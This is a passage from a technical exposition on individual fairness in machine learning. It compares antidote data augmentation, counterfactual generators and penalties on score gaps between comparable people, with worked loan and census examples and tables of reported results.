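Candidate 1 is the kind of record the method is meant to produce. The generator moved his hours to position 0.25 in the middle mode, which converts back to 42 hours, and changed "husband" to match the divorce. That change uses up the one discrete difference allowed, so his job and education have to stay the same. Candidate 4 is impossible because it describes a divorced man as a husband, but it passes the filter, which checks only whether two records are comparable. The discriminator is meant to prevent such records. Both surviving candidates get the original record's label, "over $50,000",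 and join the training set.

### Two tests on census data

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether antidote data from a trained generator reduces individual unfairness more than random comparable samples do. They trained a neural network on Adult with each kind of added data, then measured the gap for positive pairs, in which both people earn over $50,000. The upper quartile is the gap that a quarter of the pairs exceed.

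| Added data | Augmentation ratio | Mean gap (points) | Upper quartile (points) | ROC AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 33.21 | 47.84 | 88.18 |
| random | 100% | 31.33 | 44.69 | 88.25 |
| random | 200% | 30.16 | 42.51 | 88.18 |
| random | 300% | 29.48 | 39.77 | 88.19 |
| random | 500% | 27.94 | 39.31 | 88.08 |
| antidote | 44.5% | 26.05 | 35.76 | 87.95 |

Antidote data narrowed the mean gap by 7.2 points, while eleven times as much random data narrowed it by 5.3. This fits the argument about proxies, because a random change will seldom turn "husband" into the right alternative. The model therefore learns little from most random copies about how married and unmarried people differ.

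However, other explanations are possible. The random program changes a random number of sensitive attributes, and Adult has only one such attribute here, so some copies may have kept their original marital status. The two-point difference between the methods is also uncertain because the test set has so few positive pairs. Random data kept slightly more utility and needs no generator.

In the second test, Li and colleagues trained classifiers only on generated data, with as many records as the original training set. One comparison set contained random data that matched only the basic format of each feature. Another came from SenSeI, a 2021 method by Yurochkin and Sun that alters records during training to expose unequal predictions.

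| Training data | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| real records | 84.64% | 76.16% |
| antidote data | 78.48% | 74.03% |
| SenSeI's altered records | 53.81% | 67.83% |
| random data | 30.48% | 40.25% |

Antidote data comes closest to the real records in both accuracy and balanced accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide here because about three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less. In balanced accuracy, antidote data scores only two points below real data, and it leads SenSeI's records by six points, compared with 25 in accuracy.

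The result is also less surprising than it looks, because every antidote record lies within the thresholds of a real one and has the same label. It should therefore preserve most of the real data's information about income. Random comparable samples have this advantage too, but the test did not include them. The test shows that antidote data is more realistic than SenSeI's altered records, but not how much of the difference is due to the generator and how much to the thresholds.

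### When the copied label is wrong

Label copying assumes that the generated person would have had the same outcome as the original. In the bank example, it assumes that men and women with the same recorded finances repay at the same rate. Suppose instead that women repay 60% of the time and men 80%, because more of the women have debts that the records leave out. The shared score of 0.73 is then too high for the women and too low for the men.

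Now suppose the label instead records a loan officer's approval. 80% of each sex deserved a loan, but the officer wrongly refused ten of the women. Augmentation again gives everyone a score of 0.73, which closes the gap but doesn't correct the officer's mistakes. Both sexes now score below the 0.80 they deserve, because the generated men are given the women's labels, including the wrongful refusals.

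*AIM* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) looks for suspect labels before training. It gives each record a bias score, an estimate of how likely a similar person in the other group is to have the opposite label. The score weights each similar person in the other group by similarity multiplied by credibility, which is high if similar members of that person's own group mostly have the same label. Suppose the bank refused a woman who has three equally similar male counterparts. It approved two of them, who each have credibility 0.9, and refused the third, who has credibility 0.3. Her score is (0.9 + 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) = 0.86.

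The builder can then remove records with high scores or augment the data with low-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues report that both strategies reduce group and individual unfairness with little or no loss of utility. The method uses the pairs with different labels that Definition 2.1 excludes. But a high score shows only that two groups were treated differently. An approved man whose female counterparts were mostly refused also gets a high score, so someone still has to decide which label is wrong.

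Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, change the label along with the features. To estimate how a woman's loan application and the decision on it would look if she were a man, they use a generator to map her features to those of a similar man and the existing model to predict his label. This avoids assuming that the outcome stays the same, but the existing model may be the one that needs correcting. If that model scores applicants with career breaks lower, and the generator adds a career break when it converts a man's record to a woman's, the new record will get a worse label. Yao and Liu use these samples to find which training records contribute most to unfairness between groups, and they do not measure the comparable-pair gap.

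### Learning from biased and scarce data

The antidote generator learns from the same records it is meant to correct. If few women in those records are managers, it may turn a male manager into a female clerk, since Definition 2.1 allows one discrete difference. The classifier then learns that a female clerk and a male manager have the same chance of a high income, but learns nothing about female managers. Copying the label prevents the generator from introducing biased outcomes, but the generator can still reproduce bias in the other features.

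Language models that generate tables show a similar weakness. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave four open models between 20 and 100 example records and asked for new ones. They had biased a set share of the examples, for instance by linking race to the outcome. Even mild bias in the examples distorted the generated data. Instructions and preprocessing reduced the problem, but no single defence controlled every fairness measure without some loss of utility. Because the models generated whole records, including labels, and the study measured only group fairness, the result is a general warning about generators. Copying labels instead of generating them would remove part of the problem.

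A second limit is that some kinds of comparable pairs are scarce. Under 2% of the comparable pairs in Adult's training set are positive, so the discriminator learns what a comparable pair looks like almost entirely from people with lower incomes. Marital status probably worsens the shortage, because a husband and an unmarried man nearly always differ in their relationship entry and so can count as comparable only if they match on every other discrete feature. The gap for positive pairs did narrow in the first test, which suggests that the generator can partly overcome the shortage. People with unusual records are a harder case, since the generator was trained on few pairs like them and the filter may discard most of the samples generated for them.

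A generator that works well on average can still produce poor samples for small subgroups. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, warn that synthetic data can overfit to the noise in these subgroups. They tested augmentation in simulations and on predictions of which heart failure patients would die in hospital. Its effect on fairness depended on the classifier's design and on how closely the patients it was used on resembled the training patients.

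*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) mathematically analyses the effect of generator errors when generated samples are added to under-represented parts of the data until all parts are the same size. Augmentation improves fairness when the benefit of balance exceeds a term that grows with the generator's error. With a perfect generator and unlimited data, augmentation gives the same result as increasing the weight of existing records. A real generator can do better than this reweighting only by filling sparse regions with plausible new records or by drawing on outside knowledge. The analysis covers equality of opportunity, a group measure, so its results do not directly apply to the gap between comparable people.

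### Causal, language-model and diffusion generators

Several studies since 2023 propose other ways to make realistic versions of a person. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies that use tables of personal records trains a classifier on ordinary augmented data and then measures the comparable-pair gap, so they cannot confirm or overturn the results on Adult.

Causal generators start from a model of which features influence which. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, work through a law-school applicant. Each applicant's admission test score is the sum of a constant, an effect of race, an effect of sex and a remainder U that belongs to the individual. The generator calculates U from the real score, changes the race, and adds everything up again:

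new score = old score + w · (new race − old race),

where w is the estimated effect of race, and races are coded as numbers. Suppose the model estimates that a Black applicant with a score of 35 would have scored 40 if white. Counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires the same prediction for both versions.

This conflicts with matching by thresholds. If scores run from 10 to 50, the five-point difference between the two versions is 0.125 of the range. Li and colleagues allowed only 0.1 on their law-school data, so their filter would discard the new version. The causal approach treats the five points as a result of race that the model should ignore, while the threshold rule treats them as a real difference between applicants. Copying the label is also a poor fit here, because the equation for the outcome, first-year grade, includes effects of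 race and sex, so a changed applicant should get a changed grade. Zuo and colleagues add that training on real and counterfactual samples together does not guarantee perfect counterfactual fairness.

Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, replace the fixed equations with neural networks. The data usually allow many different causal answers, so the researchers add a term that favours generated versions of a person that are close to the original. On one synthetic and one real dataset, both with only continuous features, they report a better balance between fairness and predictive performance than with an earlier method. They use the generated samples in a fairness penalty in the loss, so the result does not show what augmentation alone would do.

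A language model can supply general knowledge about which features depend on race. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, asked a small Llama 3 model to change a person's race and only the features that race could plausibly affect, and to avoid stereotyping. They checked the results against causal rules that an algorithm inferred from the data. At least one rule was broken by 31.9% of the generated records on a dataset of children with suspected urinary infections, and by 22.8% on Compas. These rates are rough, because the algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes, but they show that a language model's output also needs a filter.

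Anderson and colleagues used the records to find a direction in a model's internal activations that encodes race, then shifted the activations along it instead of retraining a classifier. With plain flips, the average gap fell by 0.089 to 0.154 in three of four settings and rose by 0.165 in the fourth. With the language model's filtered records, it fell in all four, by 0.018 to 0.088. The flips from the infection data lowered accuracy by about four to five points, and the language model's records lowered it by at most two. Realistic versions thus reduced the gap by less but more consistently, although the two sets also differed in size and filtering.

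For attributes with strong ties, Dahal and Kacker train a network to compress a record into a short code until a second network can no longer recover the attribute from the code. A decoder then rebuilds the record with a new value for the attribute. They compared this method with a conditional variational autoencoder, whose code still carries traces of the old value, and with a diffusion model, which partly blurs a record with noise and then restores it with the new value. The table gives their results for changing sex in the Adult dataset.

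| Generator | Records that met the constraints | Mean distance from the original | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabChange | 99.8% | 2.75 | 46.4 |
| Variational autoencoder | 100% | 3.47 | 17.5 |
| Diffusion | 82.8% | 3.87 | 0.7 |

Diffusion was fast but did worst on both quality measures, perhaps because the noise removes part of what identifies the person. The ranking varies with the data. On a public health coverage dataset, the autoencoder stayed much closer to the original records than TabChange did. Dahal and Kacker compared only the generated records and did not train a classifier on them.

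In the clearest test of causal assumptions, *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) compared three ways of changing a chest X-ray: altering one attribute alone, letting all associated attributes change with it, and changing only those that a causal graph places downstream. In a preliminary test on coloured digits, the causal method did well with the right graph, but with the arrows reversed it did no better than the worse of the other two methods. On the X-rays, they trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs and measured the difference in ROC AUC between the best and worst age groups. That difference was 0.087 without augmentation, 0.077 when all associated attributes could change, 0.067 with the causal method and 0.062 when only the chosen attribute changed. Changing one attribute alone therefore did as well as the causal method here, but this measure compares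 groups and doesn't show whether the classifiers treat comparable patients alike.

Altering speech or text can introduce unwanted changes. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, notes that software meant to change only a speaker's gender or accent often alters rhythm and speaking rate as well. For text, a second model can filter out samples with unwanted changes. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), a program changes names, pronouns and other cues in call transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 then checks that the meaning has stayed the same. The study used the altered transcripts only to test a system that grades call-centre staff, but a developer could filter training data in the same way.

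## Penalising different treatment of comparable inputs during training

A gap penalty leaves the training records alone and adds a second term to the loss. For each record x with label y, the program takes a comparable input x′ and minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ gap(x, x′).

The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The comparable input can be a real person, a flipped copy or a sample from a generator.

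Take a man who repaid his loan and a copy of his record that changes only the entry for sex. The model scores him 0.9 and her 0.8, which correspond to logits of 2.20 and 1.39. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model have two weights. One, a = 2.20, stands for his finances, and the other, w = −0.81, applies only to women. With a penalty on the logit gap and λ = 0.5, one training step runs as follows:

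1. The program computes both logits.
2. It adds the man's ordinary loss, −ln 0.9 = 0.11, to the weighted gap, 0.5 × 0.81. The total is 0.51.
3. It works out how the total responds to each weight. Raising a lowers the total at a rate of 0.1, because his score moves towards his label. Raising w lowers it at a rate of 0.5, because the gap narrows.
4. It moves each weight in proportion to those rates. With a step size of 0.2, a rises by 0.02 and w by 0.10.

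The scores are now 0.902 and 0.818, so the probability gap has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08. Later steps may undo some of this reduction. If the women in the bank's records defaulted more often, the ordinary loss on their records lowers w again, and λ determines where the ordinary loss and the penalty balance.

The earlier example of 150 borrowers with identical finances shows the balance. Ordinary training scored the men 0.80 and the women 0.60. With a penalty on the logit gap between each borrower and a flipped copy, λ = 0.02 gives scores of 0.77 and 0.66. At about λ = 0.044 everyone scores 0.73, and increasing λ further changes nothing. If the gap is squared, the penalty weakens as the gap closes. The scores are then 0.76 and 0.69 at λ = 0.044, and they still differ by 0.004 at λ = 1.

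The value of λ means little outside its own formula. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou, in *Counterfactual fairness*, multiply the ordinary loss by 1 − λ and the penalty by λ, so their λ of 0.5 corresponds to 1 in the form above. Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *SENSEI*, set the penalty's weight to 5 for text and 40 for census records, while Li and colleagues varied the same method's controlling setting from 1,000 to 500,000. Anyone comparing two penalties should therefore compare models that reach the same gap, as Zhao and Ng do, whether or not the penalty weights match.

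### Gaps in logits, probabilities and losses

The formula doesn't specify what the gap measures. The table compares two pairs of people whose true label is 1. The model scores the man and the woman 0.9 and 0.8 respectively in one pair, and 0.2 and 0.1 in the other. The "pull" columns give the rates at which the penalty pushes the man's logit down and the woman's logit up.

| Penalised quantity | Gap, 0.9/0.8 | Pull on him / her | Gap, 0.2/0.1 | Pull on him / her |
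|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.81 | 1 / 1 | 0.81 | 1 / 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.09 |
| Log losses | 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.90 |

A logit penalty is the same for a given logit gap wherever the scores lie, so it also penalises gaps that affect no decision. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99 have a logit gap of 2.31, almost three times the gap in the table, but a bank with a threshold of 0.65 would approve both people.

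A probability penalty matches the comparable-pair gap, the main measure of individual unfairness in this field's experiments on tabular data. It has the strongest effect on predictions near 0.5 and almost none on those near 0 and 1. That suits the bank but can be a mistake with rare events. If a medical model puts one patient's risk at 1% and a comparable patient's at 0.1%, one risk is ten times the other, but the probability gap is only 0.009, while the logit gap is again 2.31.

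A loss penalty puts the most weight on pairs that the model gets wrong. The people with scores of 0.2 and 0.1 both repaid, so the model's predictions for them were badly wrong, and their loss gap is almost six times that of the other pair. If all four had defaulted, the two loss gaps would swap. For any pair, the loss gaps under label 1 and label 0 add up to the logit gap, here 0.12 + 0.69 = 0.81. A loss penalty therefore counts only the part of the logit gap that affects the loss under the recorded outcome.

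A penalty on differences in loss makes sense only for pairs with the same label. If the model gives two people each a 0.9 probability of repaying, and one repays while the other defaults, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, so it would penalise the model for treating them alike. Logit and probability penalties need no labels, so a bank could also apply them to applicants it refused, whose repayment it never observed.

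None of these quantities measures whether a pair's scores fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Scores of 0.66 and 0.64 are close on every measure, but if the threshold lies between them, only one of the two people gets the loan.

### Counterfactual logit pairing

Garg and colleagues penalise logits. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, adapts a technique from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. If g(x) is the logit for a comment x, and Φ(x) is the set of versions with other identity terms, the objective is

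Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ average over x′ in Φ(x) of |g(x) − g(x′)|.

Computing the full average would require running every version of every comment through the model, so the program draws one version at random, which gives the right average over many draws. During training, it replaces each identity term in the comment with another term chosen at random from the list. The test exchanges only one pair of terms at a time.

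The method doesn't depend on how the comparable versions are produced. A builder could leave asymmetric pairs out of Φ(x), if a program could identify them, or fill it using a better generator. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments was an attempt to leave out asymmetric pairs, but it also equalised scores for toxic comments. This happened because the penalty made the model's internal representations of the identity terms nearly identical, and the model uses the same representations for every comment. Limiting which pairs are penalised therefore doesn't limit the effect to those pairs.

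### Penalties on a similarity graph

Where a similarity graph links each person to many others, the penalty can cover every link. The usual choice is the graph Laplacian penalty,

½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

where fᵢ is the prediction for person i and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j. The half is there because the sum counts each pair twice. The name comes from the matrix L = D − W, in which D holds each person's total link weight on its diagonal. The penalty equals fᵀLf.

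Zhao and Ng propose penalising each person's distance from the neighbourhood average instead. They divide each link weight by the person's total, Pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ / Σₖ Wᵢₖ, and add

λ · (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ fⱼ)².

The division keeps people with many links from dominating the penalty. Under the Laplacian penalty, someone with 1,000 neighbours appears in 1,000 terms and someone with five appears in five. In the neighbourhood version, each person contributes one term.

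An example with three people shows how the two penalties differ. Ana scores 0.5 and has links of weight 1 to Ben, who scores 0.2, and Cy, who scores 0.9. Ben and Cy are not linked. The Laplacian penalty is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The neighbourhood version compares each person's score with the average for that person and their neighbours. Ana's average is 0.53, so her gaps to Ben and Cy almost cancel and she adds very little to the penalty. But Ben is 0.15 below his average and Cy is 0.20 above his, so the penalty still reflects the differences in score.

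Cancellation is a bigger problem when the neighbourhood average is used to measure one person's treatment than when it is used to penalise the whole model. In a connected group, the person with the highest score is always above their neighbourhood average unless all their neighbours share that score. So the penalty can reach zero only if everyone in the group has the same score, which is also true of the Laplacian penalty. The two penalties can still favour different models when they are above zero. If no two neighbours' scores differ by more than some amount, no one's score is further than that from their neighbourhood average, but a score can be close to the average and still differ by more than that amount from individual neighbours' scores.

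For classifiers, Zhao and Ng offer two ways to average the neighbours. One takes the mean of their probabilities. The other takes the mean of their logits and converts it back into a probability, which gives extreme scores more influence. If two neighbours score 0.99 and 0.50, the mean probability is 0.75, but the logit version gives 0.91. Either way, the penalty uses the gap in probability. The two versions often led to similar models.

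Graph penalties require more computation at each step than random pairing. In one of Zhao and Ng's graphs for the Adult census data, each of the roughly 27,900 people in the training set is linked to about 5% of the others, or about 1,400 neighbours. Computing an exact neighbourhood average requires a current prediction for every neighbour, while counterfactual logit pairing requires one extra prediction per comment.

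### Searching for the worst comparable input

Three other methods search for the comparable input on which the model behaves worst. They repeat the search throughout training because that input changes as the model changes.

SenSR, short for sensitive subspace robustness, comes from *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019). It is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst population within some distance of the observed one. The objective is

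minimise over f: the maximum, over populations P′ within distance ε of the data, of the average ℓ(f(x′), y).

The program may alter people's features but not their labels, and ε limits how far it may move people on average. The choice of distance makes this a fairness method. For the census data, the distance ignores race, sex and the combination of features that best predicts sex in a logistic regression, so moving a person along those directions adds no distance. In the bank example, the program could change the man's sex to female and shift his career history towards what is typical of women, while adding little distance, if that raised the loss.

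SenSR trains on the loss of the worst version and has no separate gap term. For the man who scored 0.9, with a worst version at 0.8, the loss is 0.22. For the pair at 0.2 and 0.1, it is 2.30. The search selects only versions that the model predicts less accurately. Because the man who scored 0.9 repaid, it would not select a version of him that scored 0.95, although that is also unequal treatment.

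Yurochkin and Sun's SenSeI, short for sensitive set invariance, keeps the ordinary loss and adds λ times a penalty R. To compute R, the program moves people by at most ε on average and looks for the changes that make the model's outputs differ most:

R = maximum average distance between f(x) and f(x′), subject to an average distance between x and x′ of at most ε.

In practice the program puts a price κ on distance. For each person in a small batch of records, it searches for the x′ that maximises

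distance(f(x), f(x′)) − κ · distance(x, x′).

κ increases if the chosen inputs are further away than ε on average, and decreases otherwise. The program then adjusts the model to reduce both the ordinary loss and the differences it has just found. Because ε limits only the average distance, the search can make large changes to the inputs of a few people whose treatment is especially unstable and change the rest very little.

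SenSeI's penalty applies to output differences in either direction and uses no labels. Yurochkin and Sun argue that requiring similar outputs is stronger than requiring similar losses, and that separating fairness from accuracy makes the balance between them easier to adjust. With two classes and the same label, equal losses imply equal scores, so the first argument has more force when there are many classes. For example, a model that predicts occupations might give two comparable nurses a 60% chance of being a nurse, but put the remaining 40% on "surgeon" for the man and on "model" for the woman. Their losses would be identical despite the different outputs.

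For text, both methods work on the numerical vector that a language model assigns to a comment. Yurochkin and Sun find the directions in which these vectors vary when identity terms change, and count movement along them as zero distance. The search can then alter the vector of any comment, including comments with no listed term, which counterfactual logit pairing cannot alter. However, the altered vector may not correspond to any sentence, just as a search over tabular data can produce the records of impossible people that Li and colleagues object to.

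The third method, LCIFR, penalises a gap inside the model. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, split the model into an encoder, which turns a record into a short list of numbers, and a classifier, which makes a decision from that list. A regulator states who counts as similar in a logical rule. For example, two people might have to match on every category except race and differ by at most α on each numerical feature. During training, the program searches among the people similar to x for one whose code z′ is far from x's code z, and penalises

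max(‖z − z′‖∞ − δ, 0),

where ‖z − z′‖∞ is the largest difference in any single number. If the codes are (0.30, 0.75) and (0.34, 0.60) and δ is 0.10, the distance is 0.15 and the penalty 0.05. Codes within δ of each other cost nothing, so the model has no reason to make them identical. The encoder also has to support an accurate prediction of the label, which discourages it from giving everyone the same code.

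This design allows a check that the other penalties do not. For a given person, an exact solver finds the greatest possible distance between their code and that of any similar person. If the classifier provably makes the same decision everywhere within that distance, no similar person can get a different decision, and the model is certified for that individual. The certificate covers only decisions, so scores of 0.66 and 0.95 would count as equal treatment at the bank. Some people whom the model treats consistently fail the check because the region it covers also contains codes that belong to no similar person.

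### Training on the worst antidote sample

AntiDRO, from Li and colleagues, restricts the search to a fixed list, the filtered antidote data. At each training step, the program computes the current loss of every antidote sample x̂ belonging to a person x, picks the highest, and minimises

ℓ(x, y) + max ℓ(x̂, y),

where ℓ(x, y) is short for the loss on x with label y. There is nothing to optimise inside the step, only a list to evaluate, and the program cannot choose a record that the generator did not produce.

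This looks like ordinary training on extra records, but it contains a loss gap. Since ℓ(x, y) is the same for all of a person's antidote samples, it can move outside the maximum:

max ℓ(x̂, y) = ℓ(x, y) + max [ℓ(x̂, y) − ℓ(x, y)].

The full objective is therefore twice the original loss plus the largest loss difference. Suppose a man with label 1 scores 0.9, and the antidote women score 0.8 and 0.6. The program uses the woman who scores 0.6. Her loss is 0.51 and his is 0.11, so the difference is 0.41 and the total is 2 × 0.11 + 0.41 = 0.62, allowing for rounding.

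The difference is signed, unlike in a penalty on the absolute gap. If the man scored 0.8 and his only antidote sample scored 0.9, the difference would be −0.12, which would reduce the total, and raising her score further would reduce it more. An absolute loss penalty would add 0.12 for the same pair. With only one antidote sample, there is no choice for the program to make, and the objective is just the sum of two ordinary losses.

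The sign also affects how the gap closes. For a man at 0.9 and a woman at 0.8, both with label 1, AntiDRO pushes both logits up, hers at a rate of 0.20 and his at 0.10. A penalty on the absolute gap pushes his logit down. So AntiDRO tends to narrow gaps by correcting the worse prediction, while an absolute penalty will also make a good prediction worse if that narrows the gap. AntiDRO's approach is weaker when the man is at 0.2 and the woman at 0.1. The rates are then 0.80 for him and 0.90 for her, so both scores rise quickly but the logit gap closes slowly.

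Li and colleagues also relate the loss difference to the thresholds that define comparable people. For small changes, the difference is roughly the slope of the loss with respect to each feature times the change in that feature. It therefore cannot exceed, approximately,

T_d × (steepest slope for a discrete feature) + T_c × (steepest slope for a continuous one) + N_s × (steepest slope for a sensitive one),

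where N_s is the number of sensitive attributes. With T_d = 1, T_c = 0.025 and one sensitive attribute, a slope in marital status counts 40 times as much as an equal slope in income. Keeping these slopes small would be enough to keep the loss difference small, but Li and colleagues note that it isn't necessary, because the antidote data contain only some of the changes that the thresholds allow. The approximation is also rough for categories. Going from "married" to "divorced" flips entries between 0 and 1, which is hardly a small change.

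### Average and worst-case penalties

These methods differ in whether they respond to a typical comparable version of a person or to the worst one. With Garg and colleagues' training list of 35 identity terms, a comment containing one of the terms has 34 possible replacements. If the model treats 33 of them like the original but the remaining one shifts the logit by 5, the average gap is 0.15 and the worst is 5. A random draw has a 1 in 34 chance of picking the bad replacement. Even with a fresh draw in each of the five passes that Garg and colleagues made through their data, this comment would have only a 14% chance of revealing it. Other comments that mention the same group could also reveal the problem, so random pairing is more likely to catch it than that figure suggests. A worst-case search looks for the bad replacement every time, but it needs more computation and gives more influence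 to any unrealistic or asymmetric version it finds.

A separate choice concerns how to combine gaps across people. SenSR, SenSeI and AntiDRO take the worst version of each person but then average over everyone. Zhao and Ng describe a family of penalties that runs from the average person to the worst-treated one. If rᵢ is person i's distance from the neighbourhood average, the penalty is

((1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ|ᵖ)^(2/p).

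At p = 2 this is the mean squared distance from before, and as p grows it approaches the square of the largest distance. For example, suppose one model leaves each of ten people 0.10 from their neighbourhood average, and another leaves nine of them at 0.02 and one at 0.30. The second model is about twice as fair by the plain average, at 0.048 against 0.10. The two are almost equally fair at p = 2, and the first is three times as fair by the largest distance.

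The worst-case view seems to suit individual fairness better, since a good average doesn't help the person at 0.30. But it can reduce accuracy more. In Zhao and Ng's test on employee salaries, with λ = 1, replacing the plain average with an approximation of the maximum cut the share of people above a tolerance of 0.05 from 7.6% to 1.3%, but raised the mean error in predicted salary by a third. The maximum also depends on a single person at a time, whose data may be unusual or wrongly recorded.

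### Very large penalty weights

A model that gives everyone the same score satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition, and it also makes every penalty on gaps in probabilities or logits zero. Only the ordinary loss discourages this solution, and its relative weight falls as λ rises. With log loss, the common score would be the share of positive labels. For example, if 90% of a bank's past borrowers repaid, the model would score every applicant 0.9 and the bank would lend to all of them.

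The effect of a large λ depends on which inputs the penalty connects. If it connects each person only to a copy of themselves with their sex flipped, even a very large λ removes only the direct effect of sex, and income can still count in full. In a similarity graph, chains of neighbours can connect nearly everyone, so raising λ also shrinks legitimate differences. When Zhao and Ng raised λ to 500 on the Compas data, the average gap between linked people fell from 0.28 to 0.09, and ROC AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.62. ROC AUC can understate how much the scores have converged, because it depends only on their order. If every score lay between 0.730 and 0.731, the ranking could still be good, but a threshold of 0.65 would approve everybody.

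Worst-case training on losses is less prone to this problem. Even if a builder gave AntiDRO's second term a huge weight, the model would still have to predict the antidote samples' labels, and it would do so badly if it gave everyone the same score. The same holds for SenSR while ε is small. If ε were large enough for the search to make likely repayers look like likely defaulters, a constant score might again give the lowest worst-case loss.

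## How the two training objectives differ mathematically

Augmentation and the gap penalty can produce exactly the same model because, with squared loss, the augmented loss already contains a gap penalty.

### The penalty hidden in augmentation

Take a person with label y and score f, and a comparable copy with score f′ and the same label. Squared loss, the square of the difference between score and label, makes the algebra simpler than log loss does. With the copy in the training set, the pair's total loss is

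(f − y)² + (f′ − y)² = 2((f + f′)/2 − y)² + (f − f′)²/2.

On the right-hand side, the term containing y measures how far the average of the two scores is from the label. The other term, (f − f′)²/2, penalizes the squared gap between the scores. If a man who repaid scores 0.9 and his female copy scores 0.8, the two losses are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The right-hand side splits this total into 0.045 for the average score and 0.005 for the gap.

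Nobody chooses the weight of one half. It follows from adding one copy with the same label. If the builder adds r copies of each person, the identity becomes

(f − y)² + r(f′ − y)² = (1 + r)(m − y)² + (r/(1 + r))(f − f′)²,

where m = (f + rf′)/(1 + r) is the weighted average score. Relative to the part that fits the label, the hidden penalty has a weight of r/(1 + r)². This peaks at a quarter when r = 1 and falls again with further copies. The penalty weight λ can take any value.

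Augmentation also removes some of the pressure that opens the gap, so even a penalty with a weight of a quarter can close it completely. Under an explicit penalty, the ordinary loss still compares each person's own score with their label. If men and women in the data have different outcomes, that loss keeps pushing their scores apart. With one copy per person, the part of the augmented loss that fits the label depends only on the average of the person's score and the copy's score, so it doesn't favour a gap.

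*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) derives a more general version for models that are linear in a fixed set of features. Training on altered copies has approximately the same effect as ordinary training that replaces each person's features with the average over their copies and penalises variation in the model's output between copies. With one flipped copy per person, the average value for sex is the same for everybody, so the averaging has the same effect as deleting the sex column.

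The strength of this penalty depends on the curvature of the loss. For log loss and a single copy, it is approximately

p(1 − p)(g − g′)²/4,

where g and g′ are the two logits and p is the probability at their average. Augmentation therefore penalises a given logit gap about 25 times as heavily around p = 0.5 as around p = 0.99. For the scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the approximation gives a total loss of 0.3284, and the exact figure is 0.3285. As Dao and colleagues point out, the penalty does not depend on the label for either squared or log loss. The approximation gets worse when copies differ greatly in the features that matter most to the model.

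*Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (Botev, Bauer and De, 2022) shows how much the hidden penalty matters. It compares three ways of computing the loss when training image classifiers on several altered versions of each picture. Standard augmentation computes a loss for each version and averages the losses. The other two methods average either the probabilities or the logits across versions, then compute a single loss, which removes the direct pressure on each version's prediction to match the label. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with 16 versions per picture.

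| What the method averages | Accuracy | Accuracy with an explicit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| losses | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| probabilities | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| logits | 64.3% | 75.9% |

The two alternatives' predictions for versions of the same picture also became less similar as the number of versions grew. Adding an explicit penalty on differences between predictions, with λ = 1, made the three methods equally accurate. It also raised the accuracy of standard augmentation by 0.9 points here and by 0.8 points on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The hidden penalty was therefore useful but weaker than ideal for these tasks, and a builder can supplement it with an explicit one. Very large values of λ reduced accuracy.

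### Two groups with different outcome rates

A hypothetical dataset contains equal numbers of men and women with identical relevant features. In this dataset, 70% of the men and 50% of the women repaid their loans. The model can assign any score to each sex and is trained to minimise squared loss.

Without a remedy, the model scores men 0.7 and women 0.5. Now the builder adds r flipped copies of each person, with copied labels. For every real man, the records marked "male" then also include r copies of women, so the best scores are

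men: (0.7 + 0.5r)/(1 + r), women: (0.5 + 0.7r)/(1 + r),

and the gap is 0.2(1 − r)/(1 + r).

A squared gap penalty leaves the data alone and minimises, for each pair of a man and a woman,

(man's score − his label)² + (woman's score − her label)² + λ(man's score − woman's score)².

The gap is now 0.2/(1 + 2λ), with the penalty counting each pair once. If the program added a penalty term for every person, it would count each pair twice, and half the λ would have the same effect.

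When λ = r/(1 − r), with r below 1, the two methods produce the same gap and the same scores, because both move the scores for men and women towards 0.6 by the same amount. The last column of the table shows how much the average squared error rises compared with scoring each sex at its own rate.

| Copies per person (r) | Matching λ | Men / women | Gap | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
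| 0 | 0 | 0.700 / 0.500 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.638 / 0.562 | 0.076 | 0.0039 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.633 / 0.567 | 0.067 | 0.0044 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.605 / 0.595 | 0.011 | 0.0090 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.600 / 0.600 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | none | 0.567 / 0.633 | −0.067 | 0.0178 |

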